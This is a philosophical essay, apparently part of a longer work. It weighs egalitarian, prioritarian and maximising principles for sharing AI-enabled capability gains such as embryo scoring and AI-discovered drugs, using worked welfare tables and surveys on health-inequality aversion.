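# Which principle should govern access to human capability gains from AI

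## What is being shared, and why the rule for sharing it is disputed

Distributive justice is the branch of philosophy concerned with how people should share benefits and burdens. Artificial intelligence (AI) may add a new kind of benefit. Researchers and companies use AI to look for drugs, rank embryos by their genes and give people expert help at any hour. If these efforts succeed, some people will live longer, think better or do more than they otherwise could, and others may not. Philosophers disagree about which rule should govern access to these gains. Some would narrow the gaps between people, some would favour whoever is worse off, and some would bring everyone up to a level that counts as enough.

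A service from the New York company Nucleus Genomics is an early case. It helps couples going through in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which a clinic fertilises eggs outside the body, choose which embryo to implant. According to Komando (2026), in *A Peter Thiel-backed startup says its AI can find a 14-point IQ*, the parents send in the DNA data of up to 20 embryos. An AI model reads more than 7 million positions in each genome, compares them with what it learned from more than a million people, and scores every embryo on disease risk, eye colour and IQ. The service costs about $6,000 on top of IVF. Live Science (2026) put a single IVF cycle at tens of thousands of dollars, which Medicaid, the US public health insurance for people on low incomes, does not cover. Most Americans cannot afford both. Live Science warned that as the tests improve, inequalities between rich and poor could become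 biological.

For now the gain is small. Nucleus advertises a 14-point IQ gap between the best and worst embryos in a batch, but Komando cites an outside analysis that put the advantage over an average embryo nearer 5 points. Porneso (2026), in *What Genetic Testing Can (and Cannot) Do*, explains that the scores are weak because each one adds up the tiny effects of many DNA variants, which together account on average for about 10% of the differences between people in a trait. Porneso sees more promise for common heritable diseases, and says a powerful score could reduce the risk of type 2 diabetes by at most 15%. Scientific American's *The Myth of the Designer Baby* criticizes the same service more harshly, arguing that its marketing runs ahead of the science. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM), the professional body for fertility doctors, would allow such tests only in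 research settings under ethical oversight. The benefit is therefore doubtful, but access to the tests already depends on who can afford them.

### Kinds of capability gain

A capability gain is a lasting increase in what a person can do or be, such as a longer healthy life, better memory or skilled help on demand. The phrase "do or be" follows the economist Amartya Sen, who argued for judging how well off people are by what they can do and be, not just by their income.

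AI could produce such gains in several ways. Drugs and therapies that researchers find with its help would restore or protect health. Enhancements would raise the abilities of people who are already healthy. Life extension would let people live longer than they now expect. AI tools that people use directly, such as a tutor or a programming assistant, help them get more done without changing their bodies. These kinds overlap, since a drug for a deadly lung disease also lengthens life. A cured patient stays cured, but the user of an AI tool loses the gain if they lose access, for example because the price rises. Embryo selection fits the definition awkwardly because it affects which child is born rather than making an existing person healthier or cleverer. Nucleus, for example, ranks embryos and does not edit them. Embryo selection could create inequality between the children of families who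 can pay for it and the children of families who cannot.

Only the AI tools are in wide use today. In *Update on the OpenAI Foundation* (2026), a note on the plans of the nonprofit behind OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, Taylor wrote that AI is already changing how people work, learn and get care. Taylor was more guarded about medical breakthroughs, writing of AI's potential and of "many early signs". The foundation expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year on several programmes, including work on Alzheimer's disease. For drugs, AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker* shows how far the candidates have come. As of October 2026, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. The closest is zasocitinib, a pill for the skin disease psoriasis. In two large trials, 69% to 71% of patients had clear or almost clear skin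 after 16 weeks, against 11% to 13% on placebo, and the FDA should decide in mid-March 2027, according to pharmaphorum's *FDA to decide on Takeda's psoriasis blockbuster hope in Q1* (2026). Whether zasocitinib counts as an AI drug is disputed. Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulation, and its head of research declines to call it an AI drug.

Rentosertib has a better claim to the name, since generative AI was used both to identify the protein it blocks and to design the molecule. It is a pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. In a 12-week trial with 71 patients, lung capacity rose by 98.4 millilitres on the highest dose and fell by 20.3 on placebo. A phase 3 trial, the large comparison that usually precedes approval, began in September 2026 with about 320 patients planned at 47 centres in China, and the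 main results are due around October 2029. The earlier results are encouraging but come from a small group, and only 25% to 30% of drugs get past phase 3. Bilodeau (2026), in *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?*, reports that AI drugs have tended to do better than others in phase 1, which mainly tests safety, but that the advantage may not hold up later. One AI-identified candidate for the nerve disease ALS got no further than an early trial.

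Embryo scoring is the clearest case of an AI enhancement on sale, with the weaknesses already described. Life extension is still hypothetical. Sidley (2026), in *What if the doomers are wrong and AI solves everything?*, asks readers to imagine a 2035 in which cancer is curable and healthy lifespans reach 120 or even 150, to argue that access might still be concentrated among the wealthy. This thought experiment is not evidence that such treatments are near.

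### What, among whom and by what pattern

People who argue about fair access to these gains are often answering different questions about what to share, among whom, and in what pattern.

Suppose a government wants to share the embryo test fairly. It could share money by giving every couple $6,000, but the test would be useless to couples who cannot pay for IVF. It could share access by offering both IVF and the test free, but the benefits would still be uneven. Ranking works poorly with fewer than five embryos, according to Porneso, which makes it a bad fit for infertile couples. The scores also come mostly from studies of European populations, so they predict less well for people of African, Asian or mixed ancestry. To share health, the government would first have to pay for genetic research on other populations. Capability is broader than health, because what a child can later do depends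 on schooling as well as genes. Welfare, meaning how well a person's life goes overall, is broader still and can diverge from capability. For example, a treatment that added twenty years of frailty would lengthen life but might not improve it.

The choice of population matters as much. Medicaid is an American programme, so a debate about whether it should pay for IVF leaves out almost everyone in the world. OpenAI's stated mission, by contrast, is that artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people across most tasks) should benefit all of humanity. Whether someone in Malawi has any claim on a drug that a company in Boston developed is a separate dispute, and either answer is compatible with any view about patterns of distribution.

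A distributive principle is a rule that ranks ways of sharing a good among people. Two officials might agree that health should be shared across the whole world, but disagree about whether to spend the next million dollars on a small improvement for the sickest people or a large one for the moderately ill. Promises tend to be vaguest about how to divide the good. "Benefit all of humanity" specifies who should benefit but not how much each person should get, since a technology that did forty times as much for the rich as for the poor would still benefit everyone.

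### Why the line between therapy and enhancement does not settle the pattern

Some people hope the rule can come from medicine. On this view, society owes its members treatment for illness, while enhancement is a private purchase like any other. The American Society for Reproductive Medicine (ASRM) draws a similar line for its own field. In *Use of preimplantation genetic testing for polygenic disorders (PGT-P)* (2026), its ethics committee advises against using embryo scores to select nonmedical traits and treats trait selection as outside reproductive medicine.

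The line between treatment and enhancement is hard to draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Human Enhancement* (2015) uses a working definition of enhancement as a biomedical intervention that improves human form or functioning beyond what is necessary to restore or sustain health, so the line depends on what counts as health. One approach leaves this to the professions and counts as treatment whatever their standards of care endorse. But doctors have a long history of classifying new problems as medical, and professional convention gives them no principled reason to stop.

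Another approach appeals to normal function. Treatment brings people back to what is typical for their species, age and sex, and anything above that is enhancement. Vaccines are a problem for this view because they can raise the body's defences above the normal range, yet almost everybody regards them as ordinary medicine. Powered wheelchairs are also a problem, because a strict reading would limit their range to the distance a typical person can walk before getting tired.

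Defining treatment by disease works better for vaccines, since they protect against diagnosable diseases. It also explains why growth hormone is treatment for a child who lacks it and enhancement for a child with normal levels. Its weakness is that doctors can classify new conditions as diseases. The line between treatment and enhancement is also hard to apply in practice, because most tools with an enhancing use will be introduced as therapies. A drug that improves memory would probably win approval for patients with neurological disease, and healthy people would then seek it "off-label", for a use that no regulator has approved.

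The distinction between treatment and enhancement still has meaning. Surgery to strengthen an ankle is treatment for an injured cyclist and enhancement for a healthy one who wants to win races, and the two uses may deserve different responses even though the operation is the same. But some products serve both purposes at once. According to CBS News' *A fertility start-up offering embryo testing says it helps parents* (2026), Nucleus says it screens embryos for about 2,000 hereditary diseases and also predicts height and intelligence.

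Public opinion only partly supports the line. *Public treats risks for low intelligence and heart disease similarly* (Dolan, 2026) reports a study in *Nature Human Behaviour*. When asked in general terms, people favoured screening embryos for disease over screening for traits such as intelligence. But when 1,467 Americans had to choose between two embryos, they avoided a high risk of low IQ almost as strongly as a high risk of heart disease. These choices do not prove that the line has no moral significance, but a policy that relied on it would have to go against what many parents seem to want.

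Even a perfect line between treatment and enhancement would give no rule for sharing the uses on either side. If rentosertib succeeds and a health service can afford it for only half of its patients, knowing that all of them are ill does not help it choose which half to treat, or what to cut elsewhere to treat more. Nor does calling a use an enhancement show that the market should decide who gets it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two examples from sport. When a faster swimsuit appeared before the Sydney Olympics, the International Olympic Committee arranged with the manufacturer to supply every team. Yet many people would see it as unfortunate, but not unfair, if an equatorial country could not afford artificial snow for its skiers. Both are competitive advantages and neither treats an illness, so people who respond differently to the two cases need another principle to explain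 why.

### Four principles and four policies

Egalitarianism is the view that it is in itself bad or unjust for some people to be worse off than others, though some egalitarians limit this to people who are worse off through no fault of their own. Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is in absolute terms. Sufficientarianism is the view that what matters most is that everyone reaches a set threshold of having enough. Maximising, the rule of classical utilitarians, favours whatever produces the largest total benefit, no matter who receives it.

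A numerical example helps show how these views differ. Suppose a company has used AI to develop a treatment that keeps the mind sharp into old age. Society consists of three groups of equal size, with welfare scores of 20, 50 and 80. A higher score means a better life overall, and a ten-point difference represents the same amount of welfare anywhere on the scale.

The government has four options. Under open sale, the company charges what buyers will pay, and the best-off group gets most of the benefit. Under a universal basic version, everyone gets a simpler form of the treatment. Targeted provision directs the treatment to the worst-off group, and little of it reaches anyone else. Withholding keeps the treatment from everyone.

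| Policy | Worst-off group | Middle group | Best-off group | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | 21 | 60 | 120 | 201 |
| Universal basic version | 35 | 62 | 90 | 187 |
| Targeted provision | 45 | 52 | 80 | 177 |
| Withholding | 20 | 50 | 80 | 150 |

The numbers are invented. They represent final results, including any effect a policy has on prices or on the company's willingness to invest. They also rest on the assumption that no group loses when another gains, which is false for some goods.

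Open sale has the highest total, 201, so someone who wanted only to maximise the total would choose it. It also has the highest average, because the groups are equal in size. It adds 51 points to what people had before, with 40 going to the best-off group, 10 to the middle and 1 to the worst off. The universal basic version adds 37 points and spreads them fairly evenly, with 15 for the worst off, 12 for the middle and 10 for the best off. Targeted provision adds 27, and 25 of them go to the group that began at 20.

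These totals depend on who is counted, even before any principle is applied. If the group at 20 lives in another country, a government that counts only its own citizens will record a gain of 2 points from targeted provision, all in the middle group, and will leave out the other 25 points.

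## The egalitarian answer: narrow the gaps

Most egalitarians would be uneasy about open sale, which adds 40 points to the best-off group's welfare and 1 point to the worst-off group's. Some think a large gap makes an outcome worse in itself. Others object only if somebody has treated people unfairly, or if the gap gives some people power over others. An egalitarian's reason for objecting determines which gaps they would want to close and how much welfare they would give up to close them.

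### Kinds of egalitarianism

The philosopher Derek Parfit distinguished two kinds of egalitarians in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). Telic egalitarians believe it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians believe people should sometimes aim for equality for another moral reason, usually justice. They do not think an unequal outcome is bad in itself, and they see injustice only where someone has done wrong.

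Parfit illustrates the difference with a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic. Half of humanity lives at a welfare level of 100 and the other half at 200, and neither half knows the other exists. Telic egalitarians can say it would be better if everyone were at 140, even though the average would fall from 150. Deontic egalitarians have no ground for saying so, since nobody caused or maintained the gap. Many also limit their concern to members of one community, so they would see no injustice in a gap between enhanced Americans and unenhanced Malawians, which a telic egalitarian would regret.

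They also differ over natural talent. Deontic egalitarians don't object to the random shuffling of genes, because nobody does the shuffling. But Parfit notes that they could agree that if people were able to distribute talents, it would be unjust to distribute them unequally. Enhancement makes that condition less hypothetical, because a company that sells a better memory and a government that licenses the sale could both have acted differently. It is disputed whether a company that sells to willing buyers is distributing anything. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick thought that most goods are not available to be distributed, because particular people already have a claim to them.

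Luck egalitarians care about how a gap arose. Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* holds that it is bad, because unfair, for some people to be worse off than others through no fault or choice of their own. Miller's *The Incoherence of Luck Egalitarianism* quotes the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who described the aim as "to eliminate involuntary disadvantage". On this view, an adult who could afford an enhancement and turned it down has no complaint against those who took it, but someone who could not afford it does, and so does a child whose parents refused it. Many cases are harder to classify, because a person's willingness to make an effort may be partly luck.

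John Rawls proposed a narrower principle, fair equality of opportunity. *Liberalism and Human Genetic Enhancement* (Bognar 2025) summarises it as the principle that people with equal talent and effort should be able to compete for desirable positions on equal terms, whatever their social starting point. Rawls paired it with the difference principle, which permits economic inequalities only if they benefit the least advantaged. Enhancement complicates fair equality of opportunity because it can change talent itself. If rich parents could buy cleverness for their children, those children might win every job on merit, which would not violate a rule that compared only equally talented people. To object, a defender of the principle would have to challenge the influence of wealth on who becomes talented.

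Relational egalitarians think these views focus too much on who has what. In "What Is the Point of Equality?", which *Luck egalitarianism and prioritarianism* (2000) discusses, Elizabeth Anderson rejected luck egalitarianism in favour of what she called democratic equality, which aims to end oppression so that people can live together as equals. A relational egalitarian would object to an enhanced minority that monopolised public office or treated everyone else as inferior, but might accept a large gap in welfare between groups if neither could dominate the other.

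Worries about whether people relate as equals can arise even when everyone has access. Gheaus, in *Parental enhancement and symmetry of power in the parent–child relationship*, argues that parents who enhance a child often widen their power over the child unnecessarily. Gheaus makes exceptions for enhancements that bring a child up to the level of advantage justice requires, or that instil morally required features. *Egalitarianism and Moral Bioenhancement* considers the possibility that some people could be reliably identified as more moral by biological constitution, which would threaten the idea that citizens are political equals. Branford (2021), in *Enhancing Human Lives*, adds that better capacities do not by themselves make people treat one another as equals, and that institutional changes might improve lives more.

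### The levelling-down objection

Economists often measure inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one person has everything. For three groups of equal size, it equals two-thirds of the difference between the highest and lowest scores, divided by the sum of all three scores. Under open sale, the difference is 99 and the sum is 201, so the coefficient is 66/201, or about 0.33.

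| Policy | Distance from worst off to best off | Total | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted provision | 35 | 177 | 0.13 |
| Universal basic version | 55 | 187 | 0.20 |
| Withholding | 60 | 150 | 0.27 |
| Open sale | 99 | 201 | 0.33 |

The Gini coefficient is a relative measure, so doubling everyone's score leaves it unchanged. Temkin finds the inequality worse when some people are at 2000 and others at 1000 than when they are at 20 and 10, although with groups of equal size the Gini is 0.17 in both cases. The four policies rank in the same order whether one uses the Gini or the raw distance.

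Someone who cared only about equality would choose targeted provision, and would prefer withholding to open sale even though open sale leaves every group better off. That second preference leads to the levelling-down objection. If inequality is bad in itself, removing it must be an improvement in at least one way, even if some people lose and nobody gains. Temkin gives a more disturbing example, in which half the population is blind and someone proposes blinding the other half. Many people find it abominable to think that this would be better in any respect.

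The levelling-down objection claims more than that levelling down would be wrong. As Parfit points out, a telic egalitarian can agree that it would be wrong, because other values count against it. Critics have to deny that the resulting equality is good in any way. The objection does not weaken the case for targeted provision, which helps the worst off. In the example, it matters when a government cannot arrange or afford targeted provision or a universal version, and must either permit the sale or forbid it.

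Deontic egalitarians can avoid the levelling-down objection by holding that there is reason to remove inequality only when doing so benefits the worse off. But they then cannot use the telic egalitarian's explanation of what is wrong with the world divided by the Atlantic, or with unequal natural gifts. Relational egalitarians have no reason to favour withholding capability gains merely because it lowers the Gini coefficient. A ban that prevented domination would help the people who would otherwise have been dominated, so it would not be levelling down.

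### Temkin's reply

Temkin defends the telic view directly. Applied to the treatment for ageing minds, the objection runs as follows:

1. One situation cannot be better or worse than another in any respect if there is no one for whom it is better or worse in any respect.
2. Withholding is better for no one than open sale.
3. Therefore withholding is not better than open sale in any respect.
4. If equality were valuable in itself, withholding would be better in one respect, because it is more equal.
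5. Therefore equality is not valuable in itself.

Temkin grants that levelling down benefits nobody and that an egalitarian must see something good in it. But he rejects the opening premise, which he calls the Slogan. He thinks people rarely state this premise openly and that the objection gets much of its force from it.

Temkin adapts one counterexample from Parfit. A generation can have children now and use up natural resources, or wait a few years and conserve them. Different children would be born in each case, because they would come from different eggs and sperm. If the parents use up the resources, they benefit, and their children cannot complain, since they would not otherwise have existed. Nobody is worse off, yet most people think this choice is worse. Embryo selection raises the same problem. If a couple implants an embryo with a high risk of disease, the resulting child is not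 worse off than it would have been, because the healthier embryo would have become someone else.

A defender of the Slogan could limit it to choices that do not affect who exists, so Temkin compares two afterlives with the same population. In the first, saints and sinners fare as they deserve. In the second, the saints fare just as well as in the first, but the sinners fare better than the saints. According to the Slogan, the second afterlife is not worse in any respect. Temkin thinks most people would find it worse in one respect, because mass murderers should not fare better than saints.

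The philosopher John Broome replies that the injustice is bad for the saints, so the case does have victims. Temkin answers that the saints might live in a separate heaven and never learn about the sinners, or might be happy for them. He also alters the example so that the saints' lives improve by more than any harm the injustice does them. Both groups are then better off overall, but Temkin still judges the outcome less just. Finally, he imagines an afterlife containing only sinners, who fare better than even saints would deserve. If this is unjust, it is hard to see whom the injustice harms. Broome sees no injustice there because he thinks desert settles only how people should fare relative to one another. Temkin replies that desert also has an absolute side, since people object to punishing the innocent even if the guilty suffer more.

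The Slogan's defenders might also try to rescue it by widening what counts as good for a person. If having one's deepest desires fulfilled is good for a person, then open sale is worse in one respect for anyone who deeply wants an equal society. Or some things, perhaps including fair treatment, might be good for people whether or not they want them, in which case inequality harms anyone to whom it is unfair. Both views preserve the Slogan, but critics of equality can then no longer use it to show that equality has no value.

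Temkin also uses an argument by Ingmar Persson against people who retreat from equality to prioritarianism. Prioritarians give a benefit more weight when it goes to someone worse off, even though that person gains no more from it, so they already judge outcomes by something other than how much people benefit. They escape the levelling-down objection, but they cannot consistently appeal to the idea that only benefits and harms to people count.

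Temkin shows that an outcome can be worse in a respect that harms nobody, at least if one shares his reaction to the saints and sinners. That does not establish that inequality is such a respect. A critic could say that the sinners case depends on desert, whereas no one in the four-policy example deserves more or less than anyone else. Temkin answers that simply denying the value of equality is not an argument against it. But his own starting point, that it is unfair for some to be blind while others can see, is also an appeal to intuition.

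In his pluralist reply to the objection, Temkin accepts that a world in which everyone is blind would be better in one respect than a world in which only some are, but says that of course nobody should blind the sighted: "Equality is not all that matters. But it matters some." Other ideals would also have terrible results if people pursued nothing else. Maximising total welfare, for instance, could require torturing one innocent person to give tiny benefits to enough others.

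A pluralist might score each of the four policies by its total welfare, minus a fixed penalty for every point of distance between the best off and the worst off. Open sale scores highest if the penalty is below about 0.32, the universal basic version if it is between 0.32 and 0.5, and targeted provision if it is above 0.5. Withholding never scores highest, because targeted provision has both a higher total and a smaller gap. Withholding beats open sale only if the penalty exceeds about 1.3, which would mean giving up more than a point of total welfare to narrow the gap by a point. The penalty is hard to choose. Parfit says that pluralists have no principled way to weigh equality against welfare and can only claim that a particular decision seems right.

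### Three proposals on enhancement

The four-policy example assumes that one group's gain leaves the others no worse off. Bognar (2012), in *Enhancement and Equality*, doubts that this would hold for genetic enhancement because of the social gradient in health, the pattern in which better-off people are healthier and live longer. In England this gap between rulers and subjects opened during the 18th century, when only the rich could afford new remedies such as oranges against scurvy and cinchona bark against malaria. By the early 1800s, members of the royal family lived on average 12.5 years longer than the general population. Bognar expects genetic technology to have a similar effect at first. Falling prices might not help enough, because even if each enhancement became cheap before the next one arrived, the total cost of keeping up would rise and poorer people would drop out.

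Bognar also argues that inequality could grow among people who start as equals, using a simple game called Hawk-Dove. Two people each decide whether to enhance themselves. If neither does, each gets a payoff of 1/2. If only one does, that person gets 1 and the other gets 0. If both do, each gets (1 − c)/2, where c stands for the social costs of widespread enhancement, such as fiercer competition or weaker solidarity. The result depends on c:

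- If c is greater than 1, society splits. With c = 2, two enhanced people would get −1/2 each, so it is better to refrain if the other person enhances. One enhances and the other gives way. In a large population whose members meet in random pairs, a fraction 1/c enhances, which is half the population when c is 2 and a quarter when it is 4.
- If c is between 0 and 1, everyone enhances, and everyone ends up with less than the 1/2 they would have had if nobody had done so.
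- If c is below 0, because enhanced people benefit one another, universal enhancement leaves everyone better off. With c = −1, each person gets 1.

The split in the model does not by itself create a privileged class. When c is 2 and people meet at random, the enhanced get 1 against those who refrain and −1/2 against each other, for an average of 1/4. Those who refrain also average 1/4. A lasting elite depends on Bognar's further claims that some custom will settle who gives way, and that people who already have money and power are more likely to enhance. These claims about society are plausible, but they do not follow from the game.

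Bognar sees a reason to limit access to an enhancement if it had substantial social costs. He prefers to extend access to beneficial ones through the public health system, even if society must accept some harm to reduce inequality. It may be best to let richer people buy a new technology first and to provide it publicly once the price has fallen. Bognar compares this to organ transplants, which most people would not deny to some patients just because there are too few for everyone. He adds that even people who reject levelling down should worry about a steeper health gradient, because worse health makes it harder for people to compete for jobs and other opportunities.

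In the 2025 paper, Bognar imagines a liberal democracy in which enhancements are safe, beneficial, voluntary and available to almost everyone. Many citizens distrust scientists, companies and the government, and they refuse enhancements for themselves and their children. Over generations the others become healthier and more intelligent, and the refusers sink towards an underclass. Bognar finds it hard to object to this outcome using the usual liberal theories. The two groups can have the same political rights, and the economic gains may benefit everybody. Opportunities become unequal, but the state cannot fix this by offering access that people have already declined.

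For luck egalitarians, whether justice requires a remedy for people who refuse enhancement depends on whether the refusal is a choice or a product of circumstances, such as growing up among people who distrust doctors. Bognar considers a test that counts a disadvantage as circumstance if society could not reasonably have expected the person to avoid it. He argues that a liberal society should not expect anyone to use enhancements, and concludes that the refusers' disadvantage is a matter of choice, so justice does not require a remedy. But the test as stated seems to imply the opposite, because if society cannot reasonably expect people to enhance, it cannot reasonably expect them to avoid the disadvantages of being unenhanced. His conclusion is also weaker for children whose parents refused enhancement for them, since the children did not make that choice.

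Relational egalitarians can object that the enhanced would eventually dominate everyone else. Bognar replies that preventing this would mean restricting what people may do with their own genes, which would favour citizens who think genetic change is wrong over those who welcome it. A liberal state is supposed to be neutral between such convictions, and if it stays neutral, it may have to let a hierarchy form.

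In *Enhancing Equality*, Giubilini and Minerva (2019) propose a more drastic policy, under which governments would give people from disadvantaged backgrounds access to enhancements and prohibit people from privileged backgrounds from using them. Their reason is that people's opportunities depend largely on social, biological and genetic factors they are not responsible for. In a 2015 talk with the same title, Giubilini and Minerva presented the policy as an alternative both to egalitarian arguments against enhancement and to sufficientarian arguments for it.

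Others also support the half of the policy that helps the disadvantaged. In *Rational Freedom and Six Mistakes of a Bioconservative*, Savulescu argues that regulation can enable enhancement to correct natural inequality. *The Harms of Enhancement and the Conclusive Reasons View* describes a minority whom a racist government shut out of school as children. If adult classes alone could no longer repair the damage, a later government might offer them with a drug that improves learning, which would partly correct the injustice.

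The ban is harder to defend. Suppose the government gives the treatment to the worst-off group, raising it to 45, and lets everyone else buy it. If the other groups gain as much as they do under open sale, the scores are 45, 60 and 120. Banning the best-off group from buying would lower its score from 120 to 80 and the Gini coefficient from 0.22 to 0.13, but nobody would gain. On these numbers, the ban is a case of levelling down. Its supporters must either hold, with Temkin, that equality is valuable in itself, or show that the best-off group's gains would harm others.

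Enforcement would also be difficult. Bognar cites the philosopher Peter Singer's argument that people would travel abroad to evade a ban on enhancement. He agrees that they probably would, but says this does not make enhancement morally unproblematic. That is a fair answer about ethics, but it does not show that a ban would work. The more beneficial the technology, the stronger the incentive to evade a ban. The very rich could do so most easily, so the rule might mainly bind people who are only moderately privileged. Embryo scoring would be especially hard to police, since couples can send DNA data abroad without travelling. Officials would also have to decide when a privileged person's use of a memory drug was treatment rather than enhancement. *Can Neuromodulation also Enhance Social Inequality?* suggests leaving brain stimulation unrestricted, funding research on enhancers with more equal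 effects, and adjusting competition rankings afterwards. This would avoid a ban but require working out how much each candidate had gained.

How seriously a ban restricts liberty depends on what it forbids. Moles, in *Normativity, Equal Access to Biotechnologies, and Anti-Perfectionism*, argues that some liberals give parents too much freedom to buy social and economic advantages for their children. That could justify stopping a rich couple from paying for a cleverer child, but it is a much weaker reason to refuse a rich adult a drug that prevents dementia. The ban also fits badly with Giubilini and Minerva's reason for it, since nobody chooses to be born into a privileged family. A child with rich parents and poor genetic luck would be barred from help that a poor child with excellent genes could receive. A luck egalitarian would have to weigh all of a person's unchosen advantages together,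 which would be fairer than judging by social background alone but much harder to administer.

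## The prioritarian answer: favour the worse off

A prioritarian could agree with Giubilini and Minerva that disadvantaged people should get enhancements first, but would see no reason to withhold enhancements from everyone else. Parfit called this position the Priority View and explained its focus on absolute levels by comparing it to altitude. People high on a mountain find it harder to breathe, and they would find it just as hard if nobody lived in the valley. Likewise, a benefit to someone at level 20 would matter just as much if nobody were at level 80.

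Prioritarianism therefore avoids the levelling-down objection, because it treats a loss to the best-off group that helps nobody as simply a loss. Some egalitarians try to avoid the objection too, by claiming that inequality harms the people at the bottom even if they never learn of it. Parfit (2012) rejects this claim in *Another Defence of the Priority View* because it implies that a disaster in America could have made Europeans better off even before anyone had crossed the Atlantic.

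People who want only to maximise total welfare often favour the poor too, because $6,000 usually benefits a poor family more than a rich one. A prioritarian gives extra weight to benefits for the worse off even when the benefits are the same size, and will sometimes choose a smaller benefit for someone worse off over a larger one for someone better off. On this view, low welfare makes a benefit as urgent in Malawi as in Boston, so a government that counts only its own citizens needs some other principle to justify that.

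Prioritarians still have to decide who is worse off. Parfit distinguishes people whose lives as a whole are worse from people who are worse off now. A wealthy 85-year-old with dementia may be doing badly now but have had a far better life than a healthy 30-year-old in poverty can expect. If we judge by whole lives, the 30-year-old has the stronger claim, even to a benefit unrelated to dementia. Parfit noted that Rawls and many others judge by whole lives, but he left the question open by assuming that the same people are worse off in both senses in his own examples.

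### Weighted sums and the four policies

Prioritarians usually write the value of an outcome as f(w₁) + f(w₂) + …, where each w is one person's welfare. The function f is increasing, so more welfare is always better, and strictly concave, so each extra point adds less than the one before. Because each person has a separate term, raising someone from 20 to 45 adds the same amount whether the best-off group is at 80 or at 800.

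Economists often take f from a family named after Anthony Atkinson: f(w) = w^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log w when ε is 1. A higher ε favours the worse off more strongly. A small gain to someone at 20 counts 4^ε times as much as the same gain to someone at 80, so it counts equally when ε is 0, four times as much when ε is 1, and sixteen times as much when ε is 2 (where f = −1/w). Economists call ε "inequality aversion", which is misleading for prioritarians because they don't object to inequality as such.

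| Policy | Total (ε = 0) | Sum of log w (ε = 1) | Sum of −1/w (ε = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open sale | **201** | 11.93 | −0.0726 |
| Universal basic version | 187 | **12.18** | −0.0558 |
| Targeted provision | 177 | 12.14 | **−0.0540** |
| Withholding | 150 | 11.29 | −0.0825 |

Withholding can never rank first, because every group does at least as well under each of the other three policies. Each of those three ranks first under one of these weights. Open sale does when ε is below about 0.5, the universal basic version when it is between 0.5 and 1.3, and targeted provision above that. The square root, a common choice of f, corresponds to an ε of 0.5 and gives almost a tie, with 23.283 for open sale and 23.277 for the universal version. Two prioritarians who agree on the facts and the principle could therefore still disagree about whether to let the company sell the treatment freely.

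Rankings under the Atkinson family also depend on where the welfare scale starts. Adding 100 points to every score would leave all the gaps unchanged, but open sale would then win under log w, because 120 is proportionally much closer to 135 than 20 is to 35. An alternative named after Serge-Christophe Kolm avoids this problem because it depends only on absolute differences, but its users still have to choose a parameter.

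### Asking the public for the weight

Health economists have tried to find out how much extra weight to give the worse off by asking people. In *Eliciting the Level of Health Inequality Aversion in England*, Robson, Asaria and colleagues (2016) told respondents that the richest fifth of people in England could expect 74 years in full health and the poorest fifth 62, then asked them to choose seven times between two government programmes. Programme A always gave the richest 7 more years and the poorest 3. Programme B always gave the richest 3 more years, while the poorest group's gain started at 8 and fell with each question. The point at which someone switched from B to A shows how much total health they would give up to help the poorest.

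Among the 244 people with usable answers, 82% would give up some total health to reduce inequality. The median ε, which measures aversion to inequality, was 10.95. At those levels of health, this makes a small gain to the poorest fifth worth about seven times the same gain to the richest. For a fixed budget for bowel cancer screening reminders, continuing to remind everybody yields 4,000 years of healthy life per 100,000 people, while reminding the most deprived yields 3,850. Targeting the most deprived becomes the better choice once ε passes 8, so the median ε would change the decision.

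Newer surveys with much the same questions have produced different results. *Public preferences for reducing health inequality in the US* (Shimamoto, Doran and Cookson, 2026) found a weight similar to the English one, while *Health Inequality Aversion and Rank-Dependent Income Weights in the Netherlands* (Robson, Harlass and Brück, 2026) found a much lower one.

| Survey | Usable answers | Median ε | Weight on the worst-off fifth | Weighted priority | Strict egalitarian | Favoured the better off |
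|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| England | 244 | 10.95 | 7.0 | 51% | 27% | 16% |
| United States | 440 | 9.1 | 7.2 | 21% | 41% | 33% |
| Netherlands | 472 | 5.36 | 2.6 | 73% | 14% | 3% |

The gap between England and the Netherlands comes from a single question, in which Programme B gives the poorest 4 years instead of 3 and the richest 3 instead of 7. The median English respondent thought one more year for the poorest was worth four fewer for the richest, but the median Dutch respondent did not.

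These weights can be applied to the four policies, with caution. If a point of welfare for someone at 20 is worth seven times a point for someone at 80, ε is about 1.4 and targeted provision ranks first. If it is worth 2.6 times as much, ε is about 0.7 and the universal basic version ranks first. Neither weight supports open sale. But the surveys asked about health, and compared groups whose health differed by only a sixth. Applying the English ε of 10.95, rather than the weight, would make a point at 20 worth almost four million points at 80, which probably no respondent would accept.

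The strict egalitarians in the table are a problem for the method because no prioritarian formula can represent their choice. In the last American and Dutch question, Programme B gives the richest 3 years instead of 7 and the poorest 2 instead of 3, so anyone who still picks B is choosing a worse result for both groups to narrow the gap between them. This may be a sincere vote for levelling down, but *E‐learning and health inequality aversion* warns that framing and people's limited ability to process information affect all such surveys, and that a high share of extreme answers is typical of this questionnaire.

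The American results give more reason for suspicion. The researchers excluded over half of the 965 people surveyed for inconsistent answers, such as switching back and forth. Of the 440 who remained, 286 had chosen A every time or B every time, the quickest way to finish. The median weight fell as people took longer, and it was 2.6 among the 104 who spent at least 15 minutes on the questionnaire, not counting an explanatory video. Similarly, only 5% of the most careful Dutch respondents always chose B, against 20% of the least careful. But careful screening does not always produce a low weight. A second American survey, *Health Inequality Aversion in the United States* by Slejko, Ricci and colleagues, screened respondents before the main task and still found a median ε of 12.12. Screening can also distort the sample, since older, poorer and less educated people were more likely to fail the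 Dutch checks.

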